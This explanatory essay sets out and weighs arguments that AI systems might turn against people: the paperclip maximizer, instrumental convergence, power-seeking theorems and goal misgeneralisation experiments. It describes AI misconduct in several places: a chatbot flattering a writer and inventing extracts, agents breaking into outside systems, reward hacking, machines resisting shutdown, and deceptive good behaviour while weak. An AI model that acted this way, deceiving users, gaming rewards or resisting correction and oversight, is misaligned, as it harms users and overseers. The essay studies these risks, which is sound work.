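# Why AI systems might turn against humans: wrong goals, unforeseen abilities and the absence of empathy

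## What it means to say that an AI might turn against people

The idea that artificial intelligence might turn against people is an old theme in fiction and a more recent subject of research. The version that researchers defend concerns AI systems that can plan and act with little supervision. Such a system could end up working towards an outcome that nobody intended. If people stood in the way of that outcome, or depended on something the system used up, it could do them serious harm without any ill will, just as a firm that drains a marsh to build houses can kill the frogs there without having anything against them.

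Researchers call it *misalignment* when a system acts on aims, or in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. Most misalignment is minor. Benjamin Todd, who writes on careers and AI risk, recounts how the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked OpenAI's model GPT-4o in mid-2025 for its opinion of her essays. It praised them lavishly. Later in the conversation, it emerged that the model could not open the essays and had invented the extracts it discussed. Todd guesses that it learned to flatter because the people who rated its answers during training liked flattery. Nobody at OpenAI wanted this, and it did little damage. The argument that AI might turn on people concerns misalignment in a system that could do a great deal of damage.

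Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a long blog essay defending the worry that AI might turn against people, makes its case without the more dramatic stories that tend to get more attention, in which the machine hates us or revolts because it resents its servitude. In its account, an AI would have no urge to dominate and no resentment of human control. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, similarly told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that the trouble would start if an AI "saw us as an obstacle to getting what it wanted".

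Human misuse is also a separate matter. Hinton insists on this distinction in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026), which also describes a clear case of misuse. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its programming tool, Claude Code, in an attempt to break into around 30 companies and government agencies. This was misuse rather than misalignment because people chose the targets, even though the tool did the work.

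### The argument in four premises

The argument fits into four lines.

1. A system may acquire a goal that its makers did not intend.
2. It may have abilities that they did not foresee or test for.
3. Nothing like human concern for others need restrain it.
4. If it is capable enough, the harm could be grave and hard to reverse.

Each of these is a matter of degree. A goal can differ slightly or greatly from what its makers intended, and the harm can range from a deleted database to human extinction. A reader can also dispute each premise separately. Someone might accept that training often instils the wrong goal but doubt that any system will be powerful enough for it to matter. Someone else might expect very powerful systems whose goals are easy to correct. In Todd's account, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the same neural-network methods as Hinton, takes roughly this second view. He sees getting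 AI to follow instructions and uphold human values as an engineering problem like any other, which engineers will eventually solve.

An AI's wrong goal would determine what kind of harm it does, and its capability how much. Unforeseen abilities matter because developers design safeguards for the abilities they know about. The premise about human concern is meant to answer the objection that anything clever enough to be dangerous would also see that it should not hurt people. Defenders of the argument reply with the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. They also appeal to *instrumental convergence*, the claim that many different goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. If that is right, even a mundane goal could give a system reason to act against the people who might switch it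 off.

Todd argues that an AI turning against people would be hard to reverse because people usually make a new technology safe by trial and error, and a powerful autonomous system would be much harder to roll back after the first bad error. He compares the problem to 100 chimps trying to control 10,000 humans. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are less worried about this. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they cite a run of incidents that year in which AI agents under test broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They point out that the agents' behaviour became public, and society reacted fiercely, while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and still bad at covering their tracks.

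That is a fair reading of 2026, but it is weaker evidence about later systems, because an agent that hid its tracks well would not appear in the record. Cold Takes compares the problem to spotting a coup in advance, when the plotters decide what the authorities see. Both sides would expect people to catch the clumsy agents first, but they disagree about whether people will use the extra time this gives them.

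All four premises are also claims about what can happen, so together they support only the conclusion that disaster is possible. Cold Takes argues that disaster is *likely* by default, but only on the assumptions that very powerful AI arrives in a world otherwise like today's, that developers build it by today's trial-and-error methods, and that they race ahead without specific countermeasures. Developers do take countermeasures, so this stronger claim is not a forecast. It describes what would likely happen if the countermeasures failed or nobody took them.

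### How developers make a language model

Most of the AI systems discussed here are language models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The way companies make them is the main reason to take unintended goals seriously.

Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote, whereas a language model is a neural network, a very long calculation that turns input text into output text. The output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, trillions of them in Todd's description. These start out more or less random, so the network at first produces gibberish. Developers then run it over an enormous quantity of human writing, and at each point it has to predict what comes next. For example, if a passage reads "the kettle began to boil", the half-trained network might give "boil" a probability of 5% after seeing the first four words. An automatic procedure then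 adjusts each parameter slightly so that "boil" would have been a little more likely. After a vast number of repetitions, the predictions are very good. Along the way the network picks up grammar, a great many facts, and some grasp of how people reason, bargain, comfort one another and lie, because these help it predict the next word.

A network at this stage continues text, which isn't the same as giving useful answers, and its replies can be bizarre. Developers therefore train it further, first by adjusting its parameters so that its answers become more like examples of good ones. Then they use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces answers, a judge scores them, and the procedure makes whatever earned a high score more likely next time. The judge may be a person, another model that imitates a human judge, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

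Developers choose the texts, examples and scoring used to train an AI, then examine the behaviour that results. No one writes that behaviour line by line, and Todd says "grown" describes the process better than "built". Researchers in a field called interpretability are trying to read the AI's parameters directly, but he judges their results so far modest.

A model's training score depends on what it does, not why it does it, so a good score is evidence of a good aim but not proof. Todd imagines three models: one always tells the truth, another tells the truth when it might get caught, and another tells its judges what they want to hear. All three could earn the same score in training, and the third might even earn the highest. Developers already see models earn high scores in ways that defeat the purpose of the task, which they call *reward hacking*.

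Developers can also try to get round this difficulty by giving a finished model written instructions. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI, which wanted its model Grok to sound less "woke", told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims so long as they were well substantiated. Another instruction told it to follow the tone and context of the user it was replying to. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on the social network X, and xAI later named the first instruction as one of the causes. The episode only partly supports the argument, because nobody at the company intended this behaviour, but Grok was producing bad replies one at a time rather than working towards a goal.

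The same process explains why a model's abilities can surprise its developers. Nobody specifies in advance which skills the network will acquire, so developers find out what a model can do by testing it, and they can miss abilities they didn't think to test for. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are not alarmists about AI, concede that they underestimated how quickly it could improve in some areas, such as cybersecurity.

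### Agents and goals

An *agent* is an AI model that takes actions over many steps, for example by running programs, rather than stopping after one answer as a chatbot does. The mechanical difference is small. Software runs the model's output as a command on a computer and feeds the result back to the model as new text. The model then produces the next command, and this loop can run for minutes or days. Companies want agents because a system that can carry out an open-ended request like "make me money" is worth far more than one that can only discuss how to do it. To train agents, developers give the model long tasks and reinforce whatever steps seem to bring it closer to finishing.

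A *goal*, here, is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably brings about across varied circumstances, whether or not the system consciously wants it. Cold Takes gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which works out where each possible move might lead and favours those that make checkmate more likely. If the opponent does something unexpected, Deep Blue changes its moves but still works towards checkmate. This flexibility distinguishes a goal from a habit, and it does not require Deep Blue to desire checkmate as a person desires food.

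The essay then describes an assistant with a web browser and permission to spend its user's money, which the user asks to find a great television at a great price. The assistant could compare shops, lie to a seller or exploit a security hole in a shop's website. If lying or hacking leads to cheaper televisions, a system that searches well enough for low prices may find those methods without any malice. Cold Takes considers the objection that the company would notice this behaviour and train it out, and replies that the company can only train out what it detects, so whatever goes unnoticed will survive. How worrying that is depends on how good the detection is, which is a question for experiment.

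Deep Blue shows that we can sensibly talk about a machine's goals without attributing feelings to it. The analogy is limited, though, because Deep Blue's programmers wrote its objective into the program, whereas nobody did this for language models, whose behaviour can shift a good deal with the wording of a request. Researchers have to find out case by case whether today's agents pursue any goal as steadily as Deep Blue pursued checkmate, and whether their makers would object to that goal.

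### Two kinds of empathy

Psychologists distinguish *cognitive empathy*, recognising what another person feels or wants, from *affective empathy*, being moved by it. A good swindler can read people's feelings without being much moved by them. A language model can learn something like cognitive empathy, since predicting what people write often means working out what they feel. But learning to predict text doesn't in itself give the model a reason to avoid causing distress. Later training can push a model towards considerate behaviour, and developers try hard to do this, which is why the third premise is only that nothing *need* restrain the system. Researchers can test whether a model identifies distress correctly, and whether the distress changes what it does, without settling whether the model is conscious.

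### Where prominent people stand

Some of the best-known people in this debate put a percentage on the worst outcome, but these are personal estimates that nobody has derived from data. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complains that the public takes a senior researcher's number for an expert measurement, although no one has ever observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. He is right about that, and Fortune reported that Hinton has called his own figure a "wild guess". Hinton's defence is that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. This is a good reason to act on such a number if it is roughly correct, but it isn't evidence that the number is correct.

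Opinions about the danger varied widely in 2025 and 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill us all. Soares personally puts the chance that humanity has less than ten years left at more than 50%, according to Gioino's *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026). Hinton's personal estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades is 10% to 20%. In October 2026 he described the figure as a sign of serious risk, not a specific prediction, according to Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade, but called the risk from existing models low, in a post quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher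 Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). LeCun told Forlini, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), that he is not worried "at all" about extinction, and that the agents in the 2026 incidents did what people had asked of them inside badly designed enclosures. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, likened AI to electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as a separate species. They regard the incidents as primarily a security problem and deny that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself.

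## The paperclip maximizer: how an innocent goal could end in catastrophe

The paperclip maximizer is an imaginary machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in 2003, and it has become the standard illustration of how an AI could destroy its makers without intending to harm them. The paperclips stand in for any goal that is innocent in itself but takes no account of people. Much of the dispute about AI and extinction is over how far the story generalises.

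### From a bottle factory to a paperclip machine

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described an earlier, milder version in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He pictured a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Unsaleable bottles could bankrupt the owner before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener worried mostly about speed. Checkers programs could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, and he expected machines to finish jobs before anyone understood how they were doing them. If people cannot step in quickly enough, he wrote, they had better be sure that the purpose in the machine is the one they want "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He also imagined a machine that learns to fight by playing war games. If the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine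 might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points.

The bottle factory does nothing to stop its owner from switching it off, but the machine in Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) would fight back. It is a *superintelligence*, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Its well-meaning programmers made a mistake in designing its goals, so its top goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to give it a different goal.

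The story takes up only a few sentences in a paper that is fairly hopeful about superintelligence. Bostrom thought that a machine could just as well have the goal of serving humanity, and that it would keep this goal for the same reason the paperclip machine keeps its own, because changing the goal would make it less likely to be achieved. He compared this to a true friend, who wants to go on caring about you. In his account, whether it is good or bad that a machine keeps its first goal depends entirely on the goal. He concluded that people should build superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, because it could help with other dangers such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

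Yudkowsky (2008) wrote the often-quoted line "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you" in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, adding that it could use the atoms in your body for something else. He later argued that leaving people alive has an opportunity cost, the paperclips that the machine could have made from them. This was part of a list of the argument's steps, which the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) answered one by one. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found much of the rest of the first step too full of jargon to judge.

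The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed the general mechanism in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He argued that almost any sufficiently advanced system would try to protect itself, keep its goals unchanged, and acquire resources. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play while it is off, so by its own measure almost nothing could be worse than letting someone turn it off. It would therefore resist, and it would also try to copy itself to other machines and take resources from them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reported that his nine-year-old nephew followed this easily, while adults in his audiences had stood up, red in the face, to deny it.

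*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of positions it searches. That is true of chess programs. Deep Blue could not have tried to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it represented only chess positions. Omohundro's reasoning needs a system that can model how its actions affect the wider world, including itself. A chess program has no such model, but an AI agent with access to the computers it runs on may well have one.

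*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) then named and carefully stated the two halves of the story. An agent pursues a *final* goal for its own sake and an *instrumental* goal because it helps with something else. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals can in principle vary independently. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system might not have the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine with an urgent desire to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

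Under instrumental convergence, Bostrom lists five things that would serve a wide range of goals: survival, keeping the same final goals, greater intelligence, better technology, and resources. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" for these because it suggests an inner urge. He observes that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

### The inference, step by step

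Put together, these sources give the following argument.

1. People build a machine that is extremely good at finding ways to reach a goal, and that acts on the plans it finds.
2. Its final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. The orthogonality thesis comes in here, to block the reply that anything so intelligent would have a better goal.
3. The goal has no upper limit and gives human lives no weight.
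4. The machine will make more paperclips if it stays on, keeps its goal and controls more matter and energy. This is where instrumental convergence comes in, and it would apply equally to a machine that counted grains of sand.
5. People threaten all this, because they might switch the machine off and because they use matter and energy that it could use.
6. The machine can overcome them, and doing so costs it less than leaving them alone.
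7. So it kills them, or leaves them nothing to live on.

The orthogonality thesis removes an objection to the paperclip scenario, but it gives no reason to expect that anyone will build a machine with a bad goal. Bostrom states in a footnote that he means logical possibility. He separately predicts that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. That was a reasonable guess in 2012 but looks more doubtful now, because developers of language models start from an enormous quantity of human writing, and training on it seems unlikely to produce a machine whose goal is to count sand. A model that has absorbed human concerns could still act on the wrong ones.

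The first step of the argument also needs defending, because a machine can be intelligent without steadily pursuing a goal. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) gives the usual reasons for expecting AI systems to have goals before disputing those reasons: goal-directed systems are worth money, and training may produce them even when developers aren't trying to. Some researchers go further and think that any system that plans well will be ruthless unless its developers prevent it.

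Bostrom argues that even a machine with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, might not stop once it has made them. Suppose it chooses whatever gives it the highest probability of success. After making the paperclips, it is 99% sure that it counted correctly. A second count would raise this to 99.9% and a third to 99.99%, and more equipment could always make it a little more certain. Bostrom notes that this assumes the machine faces no relevant penalty for the extra effort. If each recount carried a penalty equivalent to 0.1 percentage points of certainty, the machine would do the second count, which gains 0.9 points, but skip the third, which gains only 0.09. Modest goals are therefore safer than the story suggests, provided that developers can build such penalties into the machine along with the goal.

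It is a larger assumption that the machine could overcome everyone. Bostrom's most dramatic claims about resources concern a superintelligence with no serious rivals. He says that an agent facing competitors of similar strength, or without easy ways to gather and use resources, may find expansion not worthwhile, and that nobody fully understands how such rivalries would go. He also warns against being reassured by a machine's good behaviour while it is weak. The machine would help people as long as that led to more paperclips, but if it came to expect more paperclips from killing them, its behaviour would change at once, even though its goal had not.

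### A theorem about staying switched on

The chess robot shows that one goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines how many goals give such a reason. It uses *Markov decision processes*, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of situations and actions, where actions lead from one situation to another. A *reward function* scores how good each situation is, and an *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

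Suppose a machine can either let its operators switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, Off, or stay on and settle permanently in any one of three others, A, B and C. We pick its goal at random by drawing a value for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. For example, drawing numbers between 0 and 1 might give 0.62 for Off, 0.15 for A, 0.88 for B and 0.40 for C. B has the highest value, so this machine should stay on.

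Exact ties have probability zero, and the draw treats all four outcomes alike, so each has a 1/4 chance of being the best. The best outcome is therefore A, B or C with probability 3/4, and in those cases the machine does better by staying on. Shuffling the same four numbers among the outcomes also gives 3/4, because 18 of the 24 arrangements put the highest number on A, B or C. If staying on can lead to *n* outcomes, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1), or about 99.9% for a thousand outcomes.

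The machine favors staying on only because that leads to more possible outcomes, not because it fears death. On average, it values Off exactly as highly as A.

Turner and colleagues prove their general result by the same kind of shuffling. If a reward function makes Off the best outcome, swapping Off's value with A's produces one that makes A the best. Every reward function that makes Off best can therefore be paired with one that makes something else best, so at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function make it best to end up somewhere other than Off. This holds for agents that seek only to maximise their average reward in the long run. They apply the result to the video game Pac-Man, where running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while surviving gives the player access to thousands of others. Most ways of scoring those states make it best to stay alive, even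 though most of them are very different from the game's real scoring.

The paper also defines *power* as how well an agent could do from its current position, averaged over many possible goals. If values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, Off is worth 1/2 on average and the best of three outcomes is worth 3/4, so staying on gives the machine more power. The move that gives more power is usually also the best move, but Turner and colleagues give an exception. In their example, one move keeps three outcomes within reach and another keeps only two of those three. The first gives more power but is the better move for only a third of goals, because it is a detour unless the third outcome is the best.

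### How developers actually pick goals

The proof is sound, but it may not describe real systems, because developers do not choose goals at random. Suppose the developers in the example reward the machine for accepting shutdown, adding 0.5 to the value of Off. The chance that staying on is best falls from 75% to about 27%. If they add 1, it falls to zero. The theorem still holds, because it counts every rearrangement of the values equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements are more likely than others in practice, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may be hard to find one without bad incentives.

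Turner and his co-authors also acknowledge that the theorem covers only optimal policies in small worlds that the agent can see completely, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and rarely see everything. They expected the main conclusions to carry over but did not prove it. Turner has since criticised arguments of this kind. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) argues that developers use reward to adjust a network's parameters, and that this need not produce a system that seeks reward. If so, a theorem about what would maximise a reward function may have little bearing on a network trained with one.

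In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants that an AI's desires are random. He found that such an AI would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that leave it more choices later. He found no general leaning towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources, and concluded that the theory supports the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. The example above helps to show why. None of the four final outcomes has an advantage, and staying on is favoured only because three of them begin with the same first move. Seizing the world is likewise only one of very many possible plans. Defenders can reply that a machine with more resources normally has more choices later, which would bring Bostrom's list back in. But the strength of that tendency would then depend on the particular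 situation, and reasoning about random goals alone cannot establish it.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected the whole practice of predicting an AI's goals by counting the possible ones. Their main target was the argument that a trained AI will probably scheme against its developers because many more possible goals would lead it to scheme than not. They point out that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn. If a network trains on the answers to ten of 20 yes-or-no questions, there are 1,024 ways to answer the remaining ten, and only one is completely right. Someone counting possibilities would expect the network to do no better than chance on those ten. Networks often do very well on new questions, so training evidently does not pick from the possibilities at random.

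This is a good argument against relying on counting alone, and it weakens any reading of the 3/4 figure as a forecast. But training favours some patterns over others, and it could favour simple but wrong goals, such as pleasing whoever gives the marks. Belrose and Pope show that one has to look at what training produces, without showing that it produces good goals.

### Would a superintelligence know better?

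Many people first react to the paperclip story by thinking that a machine clever enough to conquer the world would surely realize that paperclips aren't worth conquering it for. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon turned this reaction into a precise objection in 2022. They argue that the case for catastrophe uses two notions of intelligence. Its defenders rely on general intelligence, the sort people have, to make it plausible that a machine could outwit humanity at everything, but on mere skill at finding means to an end to make it plausible that the machine would stick to paperclips. Human intelligence includes the ability to ask whether one's goals are worth having, so a machine that surpassed people at everything would have that ability too.

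Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that being able to reconsider a goal is different from having a motive to do so. The machine might write better papers on ethics than any philosopher, but it decides what to do by its present goal, and changing that goal would mean fewer paperclips. Dung also notes that an AI could overpower people by being better at a few strategically important things, not at everything. If he is right, defenders of the argument don't need the broader notion of intelligence.

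People do revise their goals, so Dung has to explain why a machine would not. He suggests that the machine's final goal really corresponds to basic human drives, like those for food and air, which people do not revise. That is not very convincing, since people have starved themselves for a cause. He also suggests, more convincingly, that an AI's final goals may come from a training process that operates independently of its reasoning, which need not be true of human goals.

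A different objection relies on *metaethics*, the part of philosophy concerned with what morality is. Suppose there are objective moral truths that people can know, and that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without having some motivation to do it, a view called internalism. A superintelligence would then know what is right and have at least some motivation to do it. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truth, and 41% towards internalism.

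Dung answers that internalism concerns what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Internalists already say that people who can discuss morality expertly but remain unmoved by it are not really making moral judgements. They would have to say the same of the machine if it declared that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. Internalism would imply only that its statement was not a sincere moral judgement, which Dung rightly says is "not comforting".

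Bostrom had prepared a similar defence by defining intelligence narrowly. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly, and a machine's danger would come from its skill at planning.

The orthogonality thesis is about which goals a superintelligence could have, not which it would probably have. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other, so that AI systems would tend to acquire both. This is compatible with the thesis. Dung's main evidence against Railton's suggestion is that developers can train systems to excel at almost any reward function, including a meaningless score in a video game. He admits that nobody has shown the same for the wide range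 of abilities a superintelligence would need, and that it may not be true beyond reinforcement learning.

### How much power is enough?

An agent can want some power without wanting all of it. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, gives the example of a father who needs money and influence to look after his children. It doesn't follow that he does best by gathering as much of both as he can, however much he already has. Instrumental convergence supports the modest claim that power is useful for many goals. A forecast of extinction needs the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI's best course overall is to pursue power even when this destroys humanity. Svarc finds this far less plausible, partly because capable systems may have many goals at once, including deference to people or a wish to avoid violence. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, also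 questions whether we can learn much about the danger of extinction from the mathematical results.

This objection doesn't apply to the paperclip maximizer, which has one goal and can never have enough paperclips. Svarc does undermine the inference from that machine to AI in general. A system that resembled the father would sometimes resist its operators but might never do anything drastic.

Yudkowsky and Soares try to make the case without a machine as peculiar as the paperclip maximizer, and their 2025 book is the strongest current statement of it. In their account, nobody types in the wrong goal. Their central comparison is with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes. Because sugar meant energy, evolution produced creatures that liked sweetness, and those creatures later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but gives them almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares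 expect that an AI will similarly pick up preferences that went along with high scores in training, and that once it has new options, it will satisfy them in ways no one intended. They think very few such preferences would be best satisfied by a world full of healthy, free people.

They then argue that people would lose the resulting conflict, even though nobody can say exactly how, just as one can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting the moves. The machine might kill people to take their resources or to stop them from building a rival, or they might die simply because its industry made the earth too hot to live on. In an interview reported in Briefly's *Forget woke chatbots*, Yudkowsky said that anything very powerful and indifferent "tends to wipe you out on purpose or as a side effect". Engineers could not learn from the failure, because the first system able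 to win would also be the last they could correct. The authors therefore want an international halt.

This version is stronger than the original because it does not need a single obsession or a random draw of goals, but it still has weaknesses. Developers test their systems and retrain them, whereas evolution had no such way to detect and correct the human sweet tooth. The claim that few preferences favour human flourishing is also a counting argument, so Belrose and Pope's reply applies to it. And a machine that controlled a galaxy would give up very little by sparing a single planet, so even slight concern for people might be enough to save them. Yudkowsky has answered that billionaires do not hand out money merely because they would hardly miss it. That is a fair reply to the hope that a wholly indifferent machine would be generous, but it does not address a machine that cares a little.

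### From capability to power over the world

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, also from 2025, challenges the assumption that a sufficiently capable machine would win. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Humans had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years while controlling very little, and became powerful through the slow build-up of technology and organisation. A brilliant AI would also need more than intelligence to become powerful, and people can decide what power to give it.

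Narayanan and Kapoor think that will usually take decades. After a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products, and then customers have to reorganise their work around them. Factories took roughly forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work inside them. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that extra intelligence always helps much. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting world events, where chance limits accuracy, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

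Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the paperclip machine would have to prove reliable in less important jobs long before anyone gave it control over something important, and that a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail in those jobs. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, which Wiener retells, a broom keeps fetching water until the boy nearly drowns. The argument seems right about a machine like that broom. It is less reassuring about Bostrom's machine, which would pass the early tests because it understands what people want and does it for as long as that serves its own goal. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of deception as an engineering problem that developers can study and reduce, and how well they can do so has to be determined by experiment.

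The slow spread of technology is good evidence against a machine that converts the planet into paperclips within days of being switched on. It is weaker evidence about computer networks, where an agent that can break into other systems does not have to wait for their owners to adopt it. But a machine that had taken over many computers would still depend on power stations, chip factories and the people who run them. To carry on, it would have to keep those people working for it or replace them before killing everyone, and the paperclip story leaves out how it would do either.

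### Possibilities and predictions

*AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's paper, separates the claim that an AI *could* develop the drives he describes from the claim that it *very likely would*, and finds strong evidence in his paper for the first. The same distinction applies throughout the paperclip argument. A highly intelligent machine could logically have a worthless or harmful final goal, and none of the objections from morality rules this out. It also follows almost from logic alone that a machine with an unlimited goal and an accurate picture of the world would have some reason to stay on and gather resources. The figure of 3/4 is a theorem, given the way the goals are drawn.

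The paperclip maximizer describes a real danger only if several predictions come true. Developers would have to build systems that pursue goals steadily over long periods, and training would have to leave some of these systems with goals that give too little weight to people. Those goals would also have to be so open-ended, and the system's other concerns so weak, that it would accept drastic harm to get more power. Tests in which models protect themselves from replacement offer some evidence about this, but only for the models and situations tested. Finally, the system would have to overcome human resistance before people noticed and corrected it. There is no direct evidence for this last prediction, and people might not survive to record any if it came true.

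## The racing boat and the moved coin: how training instils the wrong goal

The paperclip machine has the wrong goal from the start, because its programmers made a mistake. Two experiments with video games show how training can give a system a goal that nobody wanted. A racing boat illustrates *goal misspecification*, in which developers give a system an objective, reward or instruction that differs from what they want. A moved coin illustrates *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the reward is correct but the system learns a wrong goal, because that goal earned the same reward in training as the intended one. Both experiments are old, and their agents were trained only on their games, but the games are so small that one can see exactly what went wrong, which is seldom possible with a language model.

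### A boat that went round in circles

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for getting round the course. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. OpenAI used the score as the reward when it trained an agent to play, assuming that a boat with a high score would race well.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared some time after being knocked over. It drove in a circle, timing its laps to hit them just as they came back. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. CeSIA's *Misalignment Risks*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, states that the boat beat every human player, but OpenAI's figure is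 an average and doesn't show that.

DeepMind (2020) explains the failure as a side effect of *reward shaping*, rewarding a system for steps towards a result as well as for the result itself. This speeds up learning, but it can change which behaviour earns the most reward. In an example with invented numbers, the full course has 30 targets worth 10 points each, so a boat that races properly earns at most 300 points. A boat that circles in the lagoon earns 30 points a lap, so it passes 300 on its eleventh lap and can keep scoring.

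The game's designers could fix this by awarding 10 points for each stretch of the course that the boat gains and deducting 10 for each stretch that it loses. A boat that kept circling back to where it started would then score nothing overall. This works because progress along a racecourse is easy to measure. It is much harder to measure how far a conversation has progressed towards being helpful, so developers of language models have to use rougher measures, such as whether a person liked the answer.

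### A coin that moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train an agent that would learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In their version of the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else earns any, so the reward is correct for training an agent to collect coins.

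Researchers trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated game levels. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then put the coin at a random spot in new levels. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, competently dodging enemies and obstacles. In training, running right had earned the same reward as getting the coin, and running right was apparently easier to learn.

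To test whether the agent had learned to look for the end wall rather than to run right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent carried on through it all 114 times that it got there. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training had not determined whether colour or shape should matter more, so the preference for colour came from the network's own biases.

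In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with a moved coin. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies in the way. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent did slightly better only because it was better at staying alive. In one level, the agent repeatedly jumped against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

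Nothing in the agent's training distinguished the coin from the end of the level, and a person might have guessed wrong too. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe another agent that went wrong even though its training contained the information it needed. It gained a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which protected it but never earned points. The researchers trained it in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present, and then tested it in episodes of 200. After the first 25 steps it had often destroyed every monster, yet it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps did not have this problem.

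Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent can still do the intended task in a new setting, but its behaviour fits some other goal. The definition doesn't assume that the agent desires anything. It excludes plain incompetence, which usually does less damage. One of their agents learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. It got stuck and did little when the researchers turned its view upside down. But when they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed skilfully and kept losing points, although it could observe the losses.

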